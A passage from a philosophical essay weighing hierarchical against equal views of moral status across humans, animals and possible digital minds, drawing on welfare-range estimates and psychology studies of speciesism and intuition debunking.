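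One reason for caution about the figures is that Rethink Priorities scores each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. It says the results could change significantly if there were ten levels of reversal learning and shrimp reached only the second. Scientists have also rarely looked for some of these traits, and the literature review found few cases in which an animal clearly lacked one. Rethink Priorities thinks this might justify reducing the figures by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

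The researchers are more confident about some rough comparisons. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they think there is a 65% chance that the pigs, chickens, carp and salmon they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a person's.

The medians can mislead someone who wants to do the most good on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a shrimp's welfare range is 0.03 and a 10% chance that it is 1.1. The median is 0.03, but the average is about 0.14, more than four times as high. Most of a shrimp's expected importance then comes from the unlikely possibility that shrimp feel things very intensely.

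Critics have also questioned the reliance on hedonism. One reader objected that freedom, love and achievement make human lives better in ways most animals cannot share. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not much more.

That reduction makes sense if feelings make up a third of a person's welfare range and all of a chicken's, which would lower the chicken's median from 0.332 to about 0.11. If feelings make up only a twentieth of the person's range, the median would fall to about 0.017. We can't learn which proportion is right by studying chickens, because it depends on what makes a human life good. Bob Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, replied that campaigns to improve farming would often look worthwhile even if other goods made a person's welfare range 100 times as large as any animal's.

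Another reader adjusted the estimates towards his earlier beliefs. Fischer answered that such beliefs are usually about how much people care about chickens, not how intensely chickens feel.

### Very large numbers of simple minds

Even a tiny welfare range can matter a great deal if there are enough animals. By Rethink Priorities' median estimate, 33 shrimp in the worst pain they can feel would together suffer slightly more than one person in the worst pain she can feel. For silkworms, whose median welfare range is 0.002, it would take 501.

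Singer raises a more disturbing version of this problem for people who defend eating meat by saying farming creates happy animals. If we should create as much happiness as possible, they need a reason to prefer people to a much larger number of small, happy animals. Otherwise, he says, their argument implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for the animals.

Suppose the land needed to support one person could support 10,000 mice, and that the person has 100 units of welfare a year and each mouse has 1. The mice then have 10,000 units between them, 100 times as much as the person, so a world of mice is better on the total view.

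Giving mice a lower status, as long as it is above zero, only raises the number of mice needed to outweigh the person. At a status of 0.05, their welfare counts for 500, which still exceeds the person's 100. A hierarchist could set their status at 0.005, which would reduce their total to 50, but if the same land could support 30,000 mice, they would outweigh the person again.

A hierarchist can avoid the result entirely only by saying that no number of mice can outweigh a person. If that applies to all interests, relieving one person's slight headache takes priority over saving every mouse in the world from agony, which is absurd. She could restrict the claim to a person's most important interests, such as staying alive.

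A unitarian can also limit how small harms add up. Many philosophers think that no number of mild headaches could justify letting someone die, even though everyone involved has the same moral status. If a silkworm's worst pain is only 1/500 as bad as a person's, perhaps no number of such pains can outweigh a human life either. So this limit can protect people without a hierarchy of moral status, and a hierarchy would need a similar limit to protect them.

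The limit is hard to defend. It seems worse for a million people to lose a finger than for one person to die, and worse for a much larger number to break a finger than for a million to lose one. If we keep making the harm slightly smaller and the number of people much larger, we eventually conclude that enough mild headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who accepts the limit has to reject one of these steps.

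### Beings with an enormous capacity for welfare

Counting welfare equally can also favour a single being over everyone else. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more from resources than others lose by giving them up. If a loaf of bread gives a hungry person 10 units of welfare and the monster 1,000, anyone who wants to maximise welfare should give the loaf to the monster. They should keep giving it loaves until another would give it less than 10 units.

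A hierarchical view can make this worse. If a large capacity for welfare raises the monster's status to 20, its claim to each loaf is worth 20,000 instead of 1,000. Delon objects that Kagan's hierarchy counts a being's capacity for welfare twice in this way.

A hierarchist could base status on autonomy instead. If the monster can do nothing except enjoy bread, she might give it a status of 0.005. Its claim would then be worth 5, and the hungry person would get the loaf. But a monster that was also more autonomous than we are would still get the loaf.

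Giving priority to the worse off is a better response, and a unitarian can accept it. Suppose the value of welfare is the square root of its amount, the monster already has 1,000,000 units and the hungry person has 25. The loaf would take her from 25 to 35, adding about 0.92 to the value of her welfare. It would add only about 0.50 to the value of the monster's, so she should get it. This works only while the monster is doing well. If it were starving and could suffer 100 times as much as a person, it would have a strong claim even on this view.

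Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that future digital minds could make such cases real. A digital mind might have stronger pleasures than any human, experience more in each hour because it runs faster, or need very few resources. It might also be easy to copy, so a company could create millions. Shulman and Bostrom call minds that are exceptionally efficient at turning resources into welfare "super-beneficiaries", and minds with a higher moral status than ours "super-patients". Hierarchists may have to account for both, while unitarians have to account only for super-beneficiaries.

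Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people and digital minds could both do very well if they shared the future. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and people the remaining 0.01%, total welfare could be almost as high as if digital minds received everything. People could still be far richer than they are today, because digital minds would greatly increase total wealth. This compromise is appealing when there is plenty for everyone, but it does not resolve cases where a person and a super-beneficiary need the same scarce resource to survive.

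### Respect and rights

Adding up welfare may leave out part of what we owe to people. McMahan imagines someone who will die within a day and will spend the time lying in bed. Killing him painlessly would deprive him of very little welfare, yet it seems seriously wrong. McMahan thinks this is because the killer would fail to respect him as an autonomous person with rights.

The killing seems just as wrong if nobody else ever finds out, even though a utilitarian could then no longer object that doctors who kill people like this frighten other patients. It also seems wrong if the man's organs would save five others, although five long lives contain far more welfare than one day in bed.

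Some philosophers therefore suggest using different moral theories for people and animals. The philosopher Stefan Sencerz says Nozick was one of the first to consider such a view. Nozick summed it up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he did not necessarily endorse it. On this view, we may sacrifice one pig to save five, but not one person to save five.

The maxim explains our reaction to the dying man, but under it a chimpanzee that recognises itself and plans a few hours ahead would have no more protection from being sacrificed than a shrimp. DeGrazia and Millum's view is more plausible here, because it gives such animals rights that are easier to override than a person's.

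Respect for rights need not lead to hierarchy. Regan, a unitarian, gives every subject of a life the same right to respectful treatment, so on his view neither the man nor the pig is merely a source of welfare for others to use. The case of the dying man is therefore an objection to utilitarianism, not to the claim that all beings with moral standing have equal status.

But equal rights are very demanding. If a mouse is the subject of a life, we cannot give it a fatal disease in an experiment, even if the results would save thousands of children. Someone who finds this too strict can accept equal weight for equal pain and still reserve the strongest rights for beings that understand their own lives. She then needs another reason to give those rights to newborn babies. DeGrazia and Millum accept this and use separate grounds to extend rights to some human beings who are not persons.

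## How far the intuitions behind the arguments can be trusted

Someone who rejects equal rights for mice as too strict is relying on an intuition, a judgement that seems right to her although she has not inferred it from anything else. Kagan relies on intuitions even more, because his case depends largely on readers agreeing with him about examples, such as whom to help when a person and an animal have equal welfare at stake.

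These examples are imperfect evidence because a person and a mouse differ in species, how familiar they are to us, and how much we would have to give up if they counted for more, as well as in mental capacity. Someone who favours the person could be responding to any of these differences. Psychologists have tried to separate the effects of some of them.

### What people look for in a mind

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2007 that people perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain, while agency includes self-control and planning. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Moral expansiveness* that, according to this line of research, people tend to think a being deserves moral rights if they see it as able to feel, and hold it responsible for what it does if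 they see it as an agent.

This fits the view that sentience gives a being moral standing, but it is not evidence that the view is true. The features people use to judge a being's moral status may not be the ones that determine it, just as jurors may believe confident witnesses even if confidence is a poor guide to who is telling the truth.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of autonomy and sentience separately. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. Some versions described an autonomous Corion that could switch itself on and choose its own goals, and others described a sentient Corion that enjoyed a cool breeze. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".

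Describing Corion as autonomous raised these ratings by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Describing it as sentient raised them by about 0.3 in the second, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two experiments varied both descriptions at once, and sentience had a somewhat larger effect, though both effects were small. Sentience has a clearer advantage in the paper's main comparison, but that comparison combines all the reactions the researchers measured, including how much of a mind people thought Corion had.

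The first experiment cannot show that people value autonomy for its own sake, because participants who read that Corion was autonomous also rated it as more sentient, by about 30 points out of 100. In the later experiments, some participants read that Corion was autonomous but felt nothing, and they still gave AI systems more moral consideration than participants who read that it had neither capacity. So some people seem to share Kagan's view that agency counts even without feeling. In the largest experiment, participants who read that Corion had both capacities did not give clearly more consideration than those who read that it had only one, which we would not expect if people simply added up a being's capacities. But the moral consideration ratings were about robots and AI systems in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how much people thought Corion itself mattered.

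Moral concern also depends on things other than mental capacity. Crimston and colleagues asked Americans to place 30 kinds of beings and things in four rings, from those that deserve the greatest moral concern to those that deserve none. The 117 participants included in the analysis put family and friends closest to the centre. They ranked animals they saw as more sentient above simpler ones, but placed villains last, below plants, even though villains can think and feel as well as anyone else. The instructions for the innermost ring mentioned a sense of personal responsibility, so participants may have put their families there because they felt special duties to them, rather than because they thought their families had a higher moral status.

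### Species or mental capacity

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked whether people favour humans because of their greater mental capacities. Participants chose whether a human or a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease should get medicine that could treat only one of them. In one study, 250 American adults compared cognitively impaired humans with chimpanzees, some of which were unusually able. In another, 253 compared humans and chimpanzees whose abilities ranged from those of an ordinary animal to far above those of an ordinary person.

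| Who had the greater mental capacities | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (first study) | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Neither, both at the higher level (first study) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Chimpanzee (first study) | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human (second study) | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither (second study) | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Chimpanzee (second study) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

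If mental capacity fully explained the preference for humans, the preference would disappear when capacities were equal and reverse when the chimpanzee's were greater. The preference weakened but never reversed. Caviola and colleagues conclude that the main cause is speciesism, by which they mean giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species.

The studies do not quite show that people think a unit of human welfare counts for more than a unit of animal welfare. In the first study, the researchers told participants that the humans and chimpanzees could suffer equally, but an equal capacity to suffer does not make their deaths equally bad. Participants may have assumed that the human would live longer or leave a grieving family, and a unitarian could choose the human for those reasons.

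Participants also cared more about mental capacity when they compared animals with each other than when they compared humans. In the first study, 48% would save a more able chimpanzee over a less able one, while 32% would save a more able human over a less able one and 67% thought it equally right to save either human. Most participants therefore treated the two humans as equals, even though the less able one was not self-aware, could not plan, and would fall below most thresholds for full moral status, including Kagan's. That weakens any support Kagan might find in this result for equality among people.

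Cohen's view that status depends on what is normal for one's species does not seem to explain this, because that norm seems to have little effect on people's choices. To test the explanation, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans could reason as well as humans, and others that typical Atlans had only basic abilities. About 55% of the first group favoured humans over Atlans, compared with 60% of the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cohen could still be right about ethics, as Caviola and colleagues accept, but he cannot easily claim that his theory describes what most people already believe.

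Another study asked 214 participants what a rescuer should do when a human and an Atlan with equally advanced minds both need help. When the rescuer was human, 56% said to save the human. When the rescuer was an Atlan, only 14% did, while 40% said to save the Atlan and 46% said to flip a coin. If humans simply had a higher moral status, an Atlan would have the same reason as anyone else to save the human. Much of the preference for humans therefore looks like loyalty to one's own group, which cannot give anyone a higher status if McMahan's objection to relational accounts is right.

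Participants still had some tendency to rank humans higher whoever was choosing, since more of them approved of humans favouring humans than of Atlans favouring Atlans. These results come from online surveys about imaginary beings, and people might choose differently in a real emergency.

### Children and adults

Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told participants that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. The main study compared 207 American children aged five to nine with 222 adults.

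| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Save one human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save one dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| Save one human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save one pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

Given a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose to save the dogs, while 61% of the adults chose to save the human. In a smaller study, the researchers asked what someone who always does the right thing would do. The results were similar, so the children were probably not just saying which animals they liked.

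Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. This suggests that adults' stronger preference for humans does not come from having learnt more about animals' minds. Familiarity may matter, since children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans over dogs less than other children did. But the researchers did not assign dogs to families at random, and parents who care about animals may be more likely both to keep a dog and to teach their children that animals matter.

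Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, investigated whether children give less weight to species or to mental capacity. In their story, a magical snowfall had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, without changing how much they could feel. The researchers tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, then 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to favour the human over the monkey, however clever each was. American adults also preferred a clever individual to a less clever one of the same species, whereas American children showed no significant preference.

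Wilks and colleagues suggest that young people may absorb strong speciesism from society, perhaps as they learn how people use animals for food and experiments. But they compared different people of different ages, so they did not observe anyone's views changing. They found no increase in the preference for humans between the ages of five and nine, and think that any change probably comes later. Most of the children were white and lived in cities, and children who grow up on farms might answer differently.

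Even if people do learn to favour humans, they could be learning something true, as children do when they are taught that whales are not fish. Young children are also not a neutral starting point. Wilks and colleagues note that they mostly meet animals in cheerful and humanlike forms. Stories about pigs who go to school, for example, may lead a child to overestimate what a pig loses when it drowns.

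### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by explaining why people hold it. Kahane and Caviola discuss whether findings about the sources of common intuitions about animals could have this effect in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022). Applied to hierarchy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The case for hierarchy depends largely on intuitions that favour people over animals.
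2. Self-interest, upbringing and loyalty to our own species would give us these intuitions whether or not people really counted for more.
3. If we would have an intuition whether or not it was true, it is weak evidence.
4. Therefore, these intuitions are weak evidence for hierarchy.

The third premise is plausible. If a referee's brother is playing, we should put little trust in her feeling that the other team committed the foul, because she would probably have that feeling even if it hadn't.

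The second premise has a good deal of support. People benefit from eating animals and experimenting on them, and they would have to give up a lot if animals counted equally. Caviola and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were more inclined to deny that an animal could suffer if they thought of it as food than if they thought of it as a pet. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that people's beliefs about intelligence and sentience don't fully explain why they value some species less than others. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) reports that speciesism is associated with some of the same attitudes as racism and sexism, such as social dominance orientation, roughly a preference for some groups to rank above others. This last finding is weaker evidence, because someone can be drawn to a true belief for bad reasons.

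The experiments create a particular problem for Kagan, because his hierarchy depends mainly on capacities, while most people's seems to depend mainly on species. In the first chimpanzee study, 78% of participants saved the human when the human and the chimpanzee had equal minds, and 86% did when the human's mind was more advanced. So we should not assume that someone who favours the person over the dog in the painkiller case is responding to the person's greater capacities, because she would quite possibly have favoured the person even without them.

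The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a version of the debunking argument against Kagan. He thinks two kinds of mistake affect our intuitions about animals. First, we underestimate what animals can do and feel, partly because we notice happiness and autonomy more easily in humans. We also tend to blame an animal's limits on its nature when they may come from its surroundings. For example, a hen in a bare cage has little chance to show that she can make choices. Second, we underestimate how much animals matter, because we are biased towards our own species and know that giving animals a higher status would mean changing almost everything about how we live.

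Sebo adds that other reasons to help people may influence our intuitions about moral status. We know more about how to help people, can often do so more easily, and have mutually helpful relationships with them. Someone who imagines choosing between a stranger and a mouse may be responding to these facts even if she is asked to ignore them.

Kagan could try to correct for bias by giving animals somewhat more weight than they intuitively seem to deserve. Sebo replies that our sense of how much weight to add would come from the same biased intuitions. He concludes that we should rely less on simple examples and more on general principles, such as equal consideration of interests. He thinks that if we did this and corrected for our biases, the apparent gap in status between a human and a fish would disappear.

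### Replies to the debunking argument

Hierarchists can point out that unitarians rely on intuitions too. Equal consideration of interests seems right to many people partly because it explains their judgements about cases, such as that racism is wrong and that a disabled woman's pain counts fully. Lloyd's claim that a dog's stubbed toe matters as much as a person's is an intuition about a very simple and artificial example, like Kagan's.

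Sebo has a reasonable answer to this. He rejects only heavy reliance on intuitions we have special reason to distrust. People who accept equal consideration for animals usually have to give something up, so self-interest does not easily explain why they accept it. But other influences might. Growing up with a much-loved dog may make unitarianism seem more natural, and philosophers may like the principle because it is simple. We also cannot assume that a principle devised for disputes among humans holds for mice. Sebo himself says that unitarians should let what they learn about animals change their views about humans, as well as the reverse.

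Another reply is that a belief can have a biased origin and still be true. A mother who thinks her daughter is the best swimmer in the club is biased, but her daughter may still be the best. To find out, we should look at race times and ignore the mother's opinion. Similarly, if the debunking argument succeeds, it removes some of the evidence for hierarchy without providing evidence that a person and a mouse have equal status.

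This reply is correct, but it helps Kagan less than it would help someone with an independent argument for hierarchy. The mother can show us the race times, whereas Kagan's support for hierarchy comes mainly from the cases themselves.

Kagan's best reply is probably that some of his judgements do not favour him, since he accepts that beings with much greater capacities than ours would have a higher status than we do. Hierarchists can also point to the participants who saved a more able chimpanzee over a less able one, since loyalty to humans cannot explain that choice. But an animal that can plan may lose more by dying, so a unitarian might make the same choice.

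A better test would leave humans out and make the stakes equal. Suppose a tapir and a lizard, which few people eat or keep as pets, each feel a brief pain of the same intensity and forget it at once. If most people still thought the tapir's pain mattered more, bias towards humans could not directly explain their answer. That answer would be better evidence for hierarchy than any choice between a person and an animal, although people might just find it easier to sympathise with a mammal.
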